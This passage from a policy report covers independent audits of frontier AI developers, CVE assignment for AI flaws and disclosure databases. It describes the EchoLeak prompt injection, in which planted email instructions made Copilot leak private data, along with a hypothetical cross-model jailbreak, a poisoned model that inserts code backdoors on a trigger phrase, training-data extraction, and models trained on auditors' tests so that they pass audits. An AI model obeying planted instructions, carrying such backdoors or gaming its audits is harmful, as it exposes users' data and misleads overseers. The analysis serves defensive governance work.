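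Governments could run some of these exercises themselves, using what their intelligence services know about real attackers. That should produce better tests than a commercial firm can offer. But a government is unlikely to publish the details, so the public would have to trust a short statement.

The agenda also recommends purple teaming, in which attackers and defenders work together and share findings as they go. This works well for repairing a company's defences but less well for auditing them, because defenders who know an attack is coming cannot show that they would have noticed it. An automated program with access to the company's permission settings can check every day whether anyone who left the team can still open the weights. The result is quite reliable, but the program cannot detect whether a current employee is dishonest. Gekker and colleagues expect some tools, such as those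 that would verify a model's behaviour, to need research breakthroughs that may take years.

### What Illinois requires

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law, SB 315, otherwise follows the same template as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year and begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

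Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and update it annually. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the framework must cover catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance and the company's internal use of its models, so the law covers much more than products on sale. An outside auditor checks every year whether the company complies with the framework.

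The company therefore writes most of the criteria for its own audit. If the invented developer promises in its framework to "limit access to weights to authorised staff", it keeps that promise whether it authorises four people or forty. If it promises that no more than ten people will have access and that a manager will review the list every month, an auditor can check whether it has broken the promise. More precise promises expose the company to more legal risk, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

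Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, summarises the rules on independence and publication. The auditor must be qualified and have no financial interest in the developer. This presumably bars the auditor from owning shares in the developer but not from being paid by it, because the developer has to hire the auditor. A summary and a redacted version of the report must be published within 30 days, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive them. A redacted report could still be informative if it says what the auditor could access and which methods it used, but a company may argue that both must be kept secret for security reasons.

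A bad report does not lead to an automatic fine. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and private citizens cannot sue under it. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $3 million is about two days' revenue. The $1 million maximum is close to the estimated price of an AAL-2 audit, so a developer that skipped its first thorough audit might lose no money. Bad publicity and nervous customers will probably influence these companies more than the fines.

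### California's bills

California has no audit duty like the one in Illinois, according to Latham & Watkins in July 2026, but its legislature has considered two bills on who should check AI companies. SB 813, in its original 2025 form, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would set up a public registry where AI auditors enrol and people can report an auditor's misconduct.

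Brundage and colleagues warn against giving companies broad legal protection in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors. They think this would leave almost everyone worse off. How well an arrangement like the original SB 813 worked would depend heavily on how strictly the state chose the certifying bodies. A registry of auditors is less risky, but enrolment alone would not show that an auditor was qualified.

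### What the companies have promised

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. To follow it, a company needs internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside "auditor or evaluator" and an independent board committee that receives all the reports.

An outsider assesses whether the company's controls "are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). As in Illinois, the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord sets up no common auditor and no single testing method. A three-week test and a year-long investigation could therefore both satisfy it. The board committee may be the Accord's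 most useful feature, because a director who has received a written warning will find it hard to claim ignorance later.

Two of the companies have pledged to go further. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator who works inside the company could notice staff using an unreleased model, while an annual auditor might only read about it.

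Nuclear power has a precedent for embedded evaluators. According to Gekker and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor site, in addition to its periodic inspections. Those inspectors work for a regulator, whereas evaluators whose access rests on a company's promise could lose it if the company changes its mind. The value of the pledges will depend on whether evaluators can enter any system, publish criticism without permission and stay after publishing it.

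### Who would do the audits, and who would pay

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR has between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research has about 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, but it is a government body.

That may be enough for the Illinois law. If ten developers each needed eight auditors for four months, the audits would take 320 months of work a year, or about 27 full-time people. Brundage and colleagues also think broad coverage at the lower assurance levels is achievable. AAL-3 would be much harder to staff because it involves constantly monitoring every company.

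Finding auditors who are both expert and independent is a more serious problem than finding enough auditors. Many of the people who know how these companies work used to work for them and still own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar shareholders from leading an audit, but would let former employees do narrow technical tasks if they disclose their interests. They also suggest training academics and pairing large audit firms with small AI specialists.

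The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to get independent outside evaluations, but only if they can find qualified evaluators. A company that wants to avoid an evaluation can use a shortage of evaluators as an excuse, so it has little reason to help the profession grow.

The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors missed enormous frauds, as warnings about depending on a few large clients. Other professions often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to its independence. If its clients were all the same size, an audit firm would need at least ten to stay within a 10% limit, or seven to stay within 15%. That many frontier developers may not be willing to hire the same firm, so a specialist would have to find other business or exceed the limit. Brundage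 and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold for AI may have to be higher.

Insurers, large customers or a regulator-managed fund could pay instead. The paper makes payment from another source a condition of AAL-3 and calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. This would help, but the paper notes that financial auditing still has conflicts of interest more than twenty years after that board was created.

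### Whether the audit leaks secrets

Giving auditors access to a model's weights increases the number of people who could steal them. For example, if forty employees can copy the weights, giving ten auditors the same access would increase that number by a quarter.

However, most of an audit doesn't require a copy of anything. Auditors can work at the company's offices on the company's computers, and different auditors can see different parts. In one trial, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used software from the nonprofit OpenMined and secure Nvidia chips to run an evaluation in which each side kept its secrets from the other. They tested only small systems not in commercial use, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a frontier model.

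Research know-how is harder to protect, because an auditor who has seen a training method cannot forget it and may soon audit a competitor. Confidentiality contracts and waiting periods reduce this risk but do not eliminate it. Gekker and colleagues accept that companies have secrets worth protecting, but say companies should not be able to use them to veto what auditors examine, especially in high-risk systems.

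Auditors also have secrets to protect, including their tests. Brundage and colleagues report that developers often decline to guarantee that they won't train on them. A model trained on an auditor's tests may pass the next audit without being any safer.

### What to audit against

Brundage and colleagues write that no accepted set of criteria for frontier AI audits is detailed enough yet. Existing laws generally require companies to have safety policies without specifying how good the policies must be. Critics could fairly ask what an auditor's approval would mean in 2028.

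An auditor can still check whether a company's statements are true without an outside standard. For example, an audit would catch a developer that claims to review access to its model weights every month but does so less often, though it cannot show whether monthly reviews are enough.

Detailed criteria could also lock in weak tests, as they can for products, so Brundage and colleagues would set the goals and let auditors choose the methods. The Accord leaves standards and best practices to its signatories, who have agreed to meet regularly to establish them. The signatories know the technology best, but they would be writing the standards for their own audits.

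RAND's security levels could fill part of the gap before then. A developer could promise in its Illinois framework to reach SL3 and to hire a red team of matching strength every year. The auditor could report how long the team had, what access it started with and whether it reached the model weights. The Illinois template allows such a promise, but a company that made it could fail its audit while a competitor with a vaguer framework passed.

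## Deciding whether an AI flaw gets a CVE identifier

An audit report on the email agent normally stays with the shop. But suppose the auditor finds that the agent's connector reveals its password to anyone who sends a certain request. Every company that uses the connector needs to know, and a CVE identifier would be the usual way to tell them.

Whether a flaw in an AI system gets a CVE identifier depends on rules that the CVE Program wrote mainly for ordinary software, and on how the responsible CNA interprets them.

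### The rules as five questions

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, that is, to leak secrets, change data or stop the system from working. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". It does not require a faulty line of code, and a CNA may not base its decision solely on the product's use of AI.

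Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* still quotes an older version of the definition, which describes a vulnerability as a weakness in "computational logic (e.g., code)" that is usually fixed by changing the code. A strict reader could reject a flaw in a model's weights under that wording.

A CNA that follows the current rules has to answer roughly these questions:

1. Is the product publicly available, or was it ever? Online services count, but a model that its developer has only used internally doesn't.
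2. Does the flaw let an attacker do something that a security policy forbids? The policy can be a promise in the documentation or something users reasonably take for granted.
3. Is the flaw more than a way around an imperfect defence? Spam filters miss some spam, and a CNA should not normally treat each miss as a vulnerability. It can make an exception if the defence is fundamentally ineffective or contains a specific bug.
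4. How many separate flaws are there? Products that share the vulnerable code share one identifier, while products with separate code should each get their own.
5. Will the flaw become public, and which CNA should act? The CNA with the most suitable scope, often the supplier, has the first chance to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and that CNA refuses or stays silent for 72 hours, a supervising organisation (a "root") reviews the case and can give it to another CNA.

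If a CNA still can't decide after an honest effort, it should assign the identifier. It should also assign one even if no fix exists, which matters for AI because many flaws have only partial fixes.

Most of these rules use "should" or "may", and only "must" is binding, so two careful CNAs can reach opposite conclusions. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe a dispute in which one CNA did not at first consider an issue a vulnerability and another CNA eventually published the record.

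The lamp email would probably get no identifier, because the shop's mix of instructions, documents and refund limits isn't a product others can obtain. But if the connector allows unlimited refunds unless the customer sets a cap, it could get an identifier for that default, because CNAs should treat default settings that allow direct exploitation as vulnerabilities.

### Guidance that stayed a draft

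The CVE Program has a working group on AI, formed in August 2024 according to the security company Zafran. By 8 January 2025 the group was drafting a document on when AI flaws should get identifiers, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025). It also asked its members which specific cases they would accept. The program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) from two weeks later describe the answers as "surprisingly mixed".

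At a CVE Program meeting on 1 October 2025, the group presented a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. The minutes show that it covered prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files. The group emphasised that most issues arise in the applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. Board members discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. They also discussed the need for more precise guidance on how a vulnerability differs from a weakness or an exploit.

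There was no sign of a final version by December 2026, though one may have appeared without much notice. The August 2026 revision of the rules lists no AI-specific changes. CNAs therefore have to apply the general rules to AI, and the results vary a lot from case to case.

### A model file that runs code

PyTorch is a free software library for building and running AI models. Its "weights_only" setting is supposed to open a model file without running any code hidden inside. OSV's advisory *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* notes that PyTorch's documentation described this setting as safe, and shows that a malicious file could still run commands.

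This case is easy because the product is public, its documentation contained a promise that an attacker could break, and the flaw was in one library. GitHub, acting as the CNA, assigned CVE-2025-32434. The record, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), lists every version below 2.6.0 as affected, so a scanner can find vulnerable machines as it would for the shop's photo program.

The answer would be less clear if the user had turned the setting off. A malicious file can run commands then too, but the advisory's author writes that everyone already knows this is unsafe, and CNAs may decline to count well-documented, widely known behaviour as a vulnerability. The attacker can do the same damage either way, but PyTorch promised safety only with the setting on.

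### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that reads a user's emails and documents to answer questions. In the EchoLeak attack, instructions planted in an email could make Copilot pass private information to the attacker without the victim clicking on anything.

The attack broke a policy that any user would take for granted: a stranger cannot read their files by sending them an email. That is a reason to call it a vulnerability, even if getting around Microsoft's prompt injection filters, which are known to be imperfect, would not be one by itself. Microsoft accepted that it was a vulnerability and assigned CVE-2025-32711. When a supplier accepts this, other CNAs should normally agree.

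GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) is much less useful than PyTorch's record. Its description is one sentence about "Ai command injection" and doesn't mention email. The version field contains only a dash, and a tag marks the product as a service that exists only on the supplier's servers. Microsoft fixed the flaw there, so customers have no patch to install and their scanners can't match the record to any installed software.

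A customer might still want to know whether anyone stole its data before the repair. To find out, it would need to know how the attack worked and when Copilot was vulnerable. CNAs can identify an affected product by dates instead of version numbers, but Microsoft gave no such dates in the record.

The identifier may even mislead a company that relies on automated rankings. On 16 November 2026, EPSS gave EchoLeak a 7.2% chance of exploitation, ranking it above about 94% of the vulnerabilities it rates. A company that sorted its repairs by EPSS would put EchoLeak near the top 17 months after Microsoft published the record, although the company had nothing to repair.

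### A jailbreak that works on many models

A jailbreak is wording that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a researcher finds one paragraph that makes ten separately trained models explain how to prepare a poison.

The poison could kill someone, but the models have leaked no secrets, no data has changed and nothing has stopped working. A CNA could perhaps treat the developer's ban on such answers as a security policy, but it would then have to apply the rule on imperfect defences, because training a model to refuse is an imperfect defence. Both points make a CVE identifier unlikely.

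A narrower flaw could qualify for a CVE identifier, such as a bug that makes one developer's filter skip every message longer than 10,000 characters. A jailbreak that makes an agent reveal another customer's address could also lead to an identifier for the agent.

Even a CNA that accepted the original jailbreak would have trouble deciding how many identifiers to assign. The ten models have separate weights, so the rule on shared code suggests ten identifiers for one jailbreak prompt. If a developer blocks the prompt and a reworded version works the next day, the CNA may assign a new identifier or keep the old one. After a month of rewording, the catalogue could contain dozens of records that give defenders little new information.

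### A poisoned open-weight model

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Suppose an attacker breaks into the account of a developer that publishes one and replaces the weights file. The new version writes normal code unless a request contains the phrase "quarterly review", in which case it adds a backdoor to the program.

CNAs may treat a product that someone has altered to become malicious as a vulnerability, and the rules give trojan horses and backdoors as examples. But CNAs must not assign an identifier to general-purpose malicious code. A model that an attacker trains to be malicious from the start and uploads under a new name looks more like ordinary malware. A poisoned copy of an existing model, with a name one letter away from the original, falls somewhere between an altered product and ordinary malware.

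The record would have to distinguish the poisoned file from the clean one, because both might carry the same version number. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file changes, would tell them apart. People also retrain and compress downloaded models, and it may be unclear whether the hidden behaviour survives in these modified copies. The CNA could list them as "unknown", a status for products that may be affected.

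The table compares the two real records with what records for the invented cases might contain.

| | PyTorch | EchoLeak | Jailbreak | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Assigned | Assigned | Unlikely | At the CNA's discretion |
| Affected version | Below 2.6.0 | A dash | Each model tested, with the date | Hash of the file |
| Remedy | Install 2.6.0 | Microsoft's own repair | More training or filters, perhaps only partly effective | Replace the file with a clean copy |
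| Type of weakness | CWE-502, loading untrusted data unsafely | CWE-74, injection | Unclear | Malicious code hidden in a product |
| CNA's severity score | 9.3 | 9.3 | None | None |
| NVD's severity score | 9.8 | 7.5 | None | None |
| Information still missing | Which malicious files are in circulation | How the attack worked and when | How often it works, and in which wordings | The trigger phrase, unless someone finds it, and the affected descendants |

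### What a severity score leaves out

Microsoft scored the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 and the NVD scored it 7.5, using the same version of CVSS. Both judged that an attacker could easily exploit it over the internet without a password or a click from the victim. Microsoft also judged that the flaw had a small effect on data integrity and that the damage reached beyond the vulnerable component. The NVD disagreed on both points. If it changed only its judgment about the component, its score would rise to 8.6.

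Neither answer is obviously wrong, because it's hard to say where an assistant ends when it works inside a user's mail and documents. Ordinary programs can raise the same question, but their boundaries are usually clearer.

CVSS has other gaps for AI flaws. As the lamp email showed, it has no field for an attack that works one time in fifty. It also rates harm by its effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The jailbreak that produces a poison recipe affects none of these, so its base score would be 0. Version 4.0 has an optional field for safety, meaning injuries to people, but it doesn't change the score. GitHub left that field blank in the PyTorch record.

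The damage from prompt injection also depends on what the agent is allowed to do. A customer can adjust a CVSS score to its own setup, but the public score has to be based on a single setup. In the PyTorch record, GitHub assumed that an attack needs no action by a user. This assumption fits a server that loads uploaded models automatically better than an engineer who downloads a file and opens it.

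### Names for types of AI weakness

CWE avoids some of these problems because its entries describe types of mistakes, not flaws in particular products. An entry therefore needs no version number, and it remains useful when the same mistake appears in many agents.

CWE has had an AI working group, in which Cisco took a leading role. In July 2024 CWE published CWE-1426, which covers software that doesn't properly check a generative AI model's output. A connector that carried out any refund the model wrote, without checking it against the order, would have this weakness. The same release updated CWE-1039, which covers recognition systems that mishandle deliberately altered inputs, such as a stop sign with stickers on it. CWE also added AI examples to older entries on command injection, database attacks and code injection.

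A later entry, CWE-1427, covers untrusted text that reaches a language model's prompt without adequate safeguards. It seems to fit EchoLeak closely, but Microsoft's record uses the much broader CWE-74. An earlier copy of the record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), uses CWE-77, for command injection. A count of prompt-injection flaws based on CWE-1427 will therefore miss EchoLeak, one of the best-known examples.

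### Whether models should get identifiers at all

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes a detailed case against assigning CVE identifiers to models. NVIDIA, which sells AI chips and develops AI software, argues that a model is a file of numbers that behaves as its training made it behave. In its view, if attackers copy a model by sending it millions of queries, the application should have limited the queries. If a model repeats private training data, the application should have monitored prompts and responses. If a model file runs code when it loads, the fault is in the loading software, as with PyTorch.

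NVIDIA would ask two questions before a model gets a CVE identifier. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property? Would an identifier help users find and fix a problem specific to this model, or would it only record that all models are open to a certain kind of attack? NVIDIA thinks the answers nearly always count against an identifier. A possible exception is a deliberately backdoored model, because the poisoned weights are a specific file that defenders can track. Even then, NVIDIA thinks checking where files come from will often work better.

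NVIDIA compares a model to a database whose contents an attacker extracts by sending commands through an application. The database works as designed, and the fault lies with the application. But the application's author could have prevented that attack by separating commands from data, which can't be done reliably with a language model.

When many products are vulnerable because they rely on another product's function, the CVE rules require the CNA to determine whether there is a secure way to use that function. If there is, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own identifier; otherwise, all of them must share one. Much of the disagreement about prompt injection is therefore about what counts as a secure way to use a language model. The shop's refund cap arguably makes its agent secure enough. An assistant whose whole purpose is to read strangers' emails alongside private files has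 fewer such safeguards available.

NVIDIA's test is also stricter than the rules, which don't require an identifier to help anyone fix the flaw. But NVIDIA is right that, in practice, separate records for every language model's vulnerability to prompt injection would only add noise.

The opposing view is that defenders can't coordinate on a flaw without a shared name for it. Zafran argues that AI-specific problems take longer to fix after discovery because they lack identifiers. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* calls for new AI vulnerability standards to be built into established systems such as the CVE Program. Both companies sell security products, but the problem they describe is easy to imagine. Suppose a researcher publishes an attack under a catchy name, the model's developer announces "improved robustness" and the connector's maker reports "a prompt-handling fix".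 The shop can't tell whether all three are describing the same flaw.

A CVE identifier seems worthwhile when it lets a defender act differently. A defender who learns that a particular model file is poisoned can delete it. If a strange string of characters makes version 3 of a model ignore its operator, but not versions 2 or 4, the defender can switch versions. Switching doesn't help against a jailbreak that works on every model, and a CWE entry or a general warning would be just as useful there.

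Existing records can't settle whether most AI flaws are in applications. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) reports that an automated system sorted about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 and found about 1.57% relevant to AI. Traditional flaws in AI supply chains made up 1.05% of all records, and direct attacks on AI made up 0.52%, or roughly 670 records. If the system wrongly put one ordinary record in 200 into the direct-attack group, those mistakes would account for nearly all of it. More fundamentally, if CNAs rarely give identifiers to flaws in models, such flaws will be rare in the catalogue however common they are.

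### A catalogue under strain

CNAs face these hard cases while ordinary reports are arriving at a record rate. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), CNAs published 48,171 records in 2025 and 18,247 by mid-April 2026, about 28% more than in the same period of 2025. In February, FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, forecast about 50,000 records for 2026. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco later forecast 70,135. He therefore expected the pace to keep rising, because the mid-April average of 174 a day would give about 63,500 for the year.

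AI tools have caused at least part of the increase by helping people find flaws and write reports. GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 identifiers by August 2026 (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). Madison Ficorilli of GitHub said inaccurate AI-generated reports flooded software maintainers in the first four months of the year. Later reports were mostly valid, but the bad ones had become harder to recognise.

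People who handle these reports described similar problems at a CVE Program (2026) forum on 30 July, including duplicates, exaggerated severity and growing backlogs. Gamblin told the forum that CVE exists to name vulnerabilities, so a longer list doesn't by itself mean more danger. He also attributed some of the growth to the larger number of CNAs. He is probably right about the danger, but somebody still has to check each report. Katie Noble, a programme board member, told a conference in August that she did not think the programme could keep up.

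The strain was already affecting the NVD in April. NIST used to aim to add severity scores and product details to every CVE record, but now does so only for records that meet certain criteria. The others still appear in the database, labeled "Not Scheduled". NIST says it enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026). That was about 6,000 fewer than CNAs published. If Gamblin's forecast is right and NIST enriches records at the same rate, the gap in 2026 would be about 28,000 records. Harold Booth of NIST said in April that the backlog was still growing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

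The Hacker News (2026) reports that NIST also no longer routinely gives its own severity score when the CNA has provided one. NIST moved unprocessed records from before March 2026 into the "Not Scheduled" group, though anyone can email NIST to ask it to process a particular one.

This matters for AI flaws because outsiders have little experience scoring them. If Microsoft published the EchoLeak record today, readers would probably see only Microsoft's score of 9.3. That was the higher of the two scores EchoLeak received, but another supplier might prefer a low score for its own product. A poisoned model could also go without the standard product name that scanners use, especially if few organisations run it.

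### What OpenAI and Anthropic can now assign

In August 2026 Cybersecurity Dive reported that the CVE Program had recently made OpenAI and Anthropic temporary CNAs. The pilot covers flaws that AI models find in other people's software, not flaws in ChatGPT or Claude.

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets the terms for an initial six months. A person must validate each finding, and the AI company must provide reproducible evidence. If Claude finds a memory bug in a photo program maintained by two volunteers, Anthropic must tell them they can choose a CNA, and it may publish a record itself if no CNA has done so after 72 hours. Anthropic is not allowed to assign an identifier to a bug Claude finds in Microsoft Word, because Microsoft is a CNA for its own products.

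Under the terms, the pilot should focus research on "frontier labs' products and applications" that many people use. The phrase is ambiguous, but it probably does not mean the labs' own products, because the other requirements deal with contacting outside suppliers and avoiding products that already have a CNA.

The pilot could indirectly help secure AI systems, since AI models may find bugs in the ordinary libraries those systems depend on. It could also add to the queue of reports that human reviewers have to check. It gives researchers who discover a jailbreak or a poisoned model no new way to report it, so they may have to use a database or disclosure scheme outside CVE.

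## Recording and disclosing AI flaws that get no CVE identifier

Suppose a researcher tests the chatbot version of the language model that the shop rents. When asked to continue a certain kind of list, the chatbot sometimes prints a real person's email address and phone number, apparently memorised from its training data. The developer, which is the CNA for its own products, refuses to assign a CVE identifier. It argues that no code is broken and that training a model to withhold personal data is a known, imperfect defence.

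Another CNA might have decided differently. Either way, the shop needs to know about the flaw, because its agent could send a stranger's phone number to a customer. So do other developers, whose models may leak in the same way.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) mentions a similar real case. In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to output text from its training data. They told OpenAI privately and waited 90 days before publishing, as is common for ordinary software flaws.

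### Where to send the report

Only the developer can retrain the model or filter its replies, so the researcher should usually report the flaw to the developer first. Finding the right form can be difficult. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. OpenAI has one form for security vulnerabilities and another for content that breaks its policies, and a report of a leaked phone number could belong on either. Google recognises four kinds of prompt attack, but its bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws, covers only three. Anthropic takes vulnerability reports through the bounty company HackerOne, while the model safety bounty it announced in 2024 was by invitation only.

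The forms also tend to omit details that developers need. To reproduce a leak, a developer must know the model's version and whether the researcher used the website, the programming interface or another company's product. Longpre and colleagues found that most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

A researcher who would rather not deal with the developer directly can use 0DIN, a bounty programme run by Mozilla. It accepts reports of flaws in any company's AI system and contacts the companies affected. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University also accepts reports, including anonymous ones, about any system and coordinates repairs among several companies.

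In 2019 the security company Skylight Cyber found a way to get malicious programs past Cylance's antivirus software, which relied on machine learning. The flaw never received a CVE identifier, according to Cattell and colleagues, but CERT/CC published a note about it.

A coordinator matters most when several models have the same flaw. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the flaw reports they receive or share them with competitors. If a researcher tells only one developer, the others may never hear about the flaw.

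A sensible order would be to tell the developer first, bring in CERT/CC if other models leak too, and submit the flaw to a public database once it is fixed or an agreed deadline passes. A bounty may pay better, but the researcher should check whether its rules restrict publication.

### What one entry stands for

The public databases differ mainly in what they count.

| Database | One entry stands for | Who may submit | Who checks | Size or latest update |
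|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVID | One documented failure, or a type of failure that recurs | Anyone | AVID | 277 reports added in early 2026 |
| MITRE ATLAS | One attack technique, or a case study of an attack | Anyone can propose one | MITRE | About 170 techniques and 57 case studies, with monthly releases |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | One incident involving an AI system | Anyone with an incident to report | MITRE | Launched September 2024, no public total |
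| AI Incident Database | One harmful event and the news reports about it | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | Its editors | More than 1,000 incidents |
| OECD incident monitor | One event in the news, labelled an incident or a hazard | No public form | Mostly software | Thousands of events |

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) comes closest to what the researcher needs. In AVID's *Database*, a "report" documents one occurrence of a failure, while a "vulnerability" describes a failure that recurs. AVID modelled its vulnerabilities on CVE records and started with 13 vulnerabilities and five reports. Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID* that it has since stopped adding vulnerabilities and records every new submission as a report, because the field has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is.

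The 277 reports that AVID added do not each describe a newly discovered AI flaw. The first 58 on its 2026 list concern flaws that already have CVE identifiers, most of them in ordinary software. The next 66 concern jailbreaks and prompt injections, and most of these reports cover several models. At least 51 later reports concern a single model, Kimi K2, because AVID gave each test in an automated scan its own report. One of those tests tries to make the model repeat a word until it prints training data, much like the 2023 attack on ChatGPT. AVID could record the researcher's leak as one report, or as twenty if it counted every wording separately.

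ATLAS, run by the nonprofit MITRE, catalogues the methods attackers use against AI systems. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025. EC-Council has since counted 170 techniques, presumably including sub-techniques. The catalogue was still growing in 2026, and CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* describes a release from 27 May. ATLAS also labels techniques by how much evidence supports them, so defenders can tell laboratory demonstrations from attacks criminals have used. But ATLAS does not list the products each technique affects. The shop could learn from it that attackers extract training data from models, but not whether its own model is vulnerable.

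MITRE's incident-sharing site (MITRE CTID, 2024) collects incident reports and distributes them with sensitive details removed. Its form has 53 fields, 15 of them compulsory. Of the forms Longpre and colleagues examined, only the US cybersecurity agency's requires more answers, though it has fewer fields. A company with a security team can probably manage MITRE's form, but it is a lot to ask of an individual who happens to find a leak.

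The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor follow events in the news. The researcher's leak has not reached the news, so it would be hard to enter in either. The monitor's entries can also be very broad. OECD's *AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerabilities Leads to Cybersecurity Breaches in 2026* (2026) treats a doubling in the number of software flaws found and break-ins at several organisations as one incident. An AI system wrote the summary. Such an entry is useful for following trends, but a defender can't use it to check whether a machine has a particular flaw.

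None of these databases replaces CVE, which provides shared numbers and a procedure for settling disputes. AVID assigns numbers, but developers have no agreed duty to use them in their announcements. The shop could therefore read about the leak in AVID and still not know whether the developer's next update fixed it.

### Proposals since 2024

In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, which would adapt the usual procedure for disclosing software vulnerabilities to AI. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. The developer would have to state both in a detailed model card, which describes the model's purpose and known problems.

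The leak would go through these steps:

1. The researcher submits the prompts, the chatbot's replies and an explanation of how they contradict the model card.
2. The developer checks whether the samples support the claim.
3. The developer decides whether the behaviour violates the card, for example because the card promises that the model won't reveal personal data.
4. If the developer rejects the report, the researcher can appeal to an independent panel, which may see confidential data that the researcher may not.
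5. If the developer or the panel accepts the report, a program repeats the test from time to time, in case a later model has the same flaw.

The independent panel is the best part of the proposal, because the developer is often the only party that can verify a leak and has a reason to deny it. The model card is the weak point, because a developer could write that its model "may reproduce text from its training data" and so turn the leak into a known limitation. Cattell and colleagues would let the panel widen the scope to cover common uses, and they recommend disclosing harmful flaws even outside it. These measures would help only if developers accepted the panel's authority.

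*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a partial trial of the proposal in August 2024, in which 495 hackers tested OLMo, a language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Representatives of OLMo's safety programme decided whether to change the model's documentation and paid people who had shown that a change was needed. The trial suggests that the process can work when the developer has invited criticism, but it is weaker evidence that the process would work with a company reluctant to admit a flaw.

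Fazelnia and colleagues proposed a separate AI vulnerability database, which nobody seems to have built. It would have its own identifiers and its own organisations to assign them. Each entry would have 15 fields, including the model's details, the root cause and the repair, but not how often an attack works or how many times it was tried.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper led by Shayne Longpre, proposed a standard report form, disclosure programmes that protect researchers from legal action, and a shared system for sending reports to every affected developer. FLARE-AI, presented in 2026 by a team also led by Longpre, implements the form and the shared system in software.

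The FLARE-AI form has up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form stops and directs the researcher to the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence can be a crime. Otherwise, the software produces a machine-readable record and offers to send it to developers, coordinators and databases, without keeping a central copy.

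Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some organisations have committed to receiving reports through FLARE-AI, which is a better sign of adoption than the 2024 proposals had. But a developer can ignore the reports it receives, and the team has not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

Records can easily contain mistakes, and the team's own example has two. It describes an attack that extracted part of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, but lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system. It also lists the flaw as having already caused real-world harm, although the researchers found it through testing. A structured form makes such mistakes easier to notice, but somebody still has to check the entries.

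### Legal protection for the researcher

To measure the leak, the researcher has to make the chatbot reveal strangers' personal data hundreds of times, which probably breaks its terms of use. The developer could close the researcher's account or threaten to sue.

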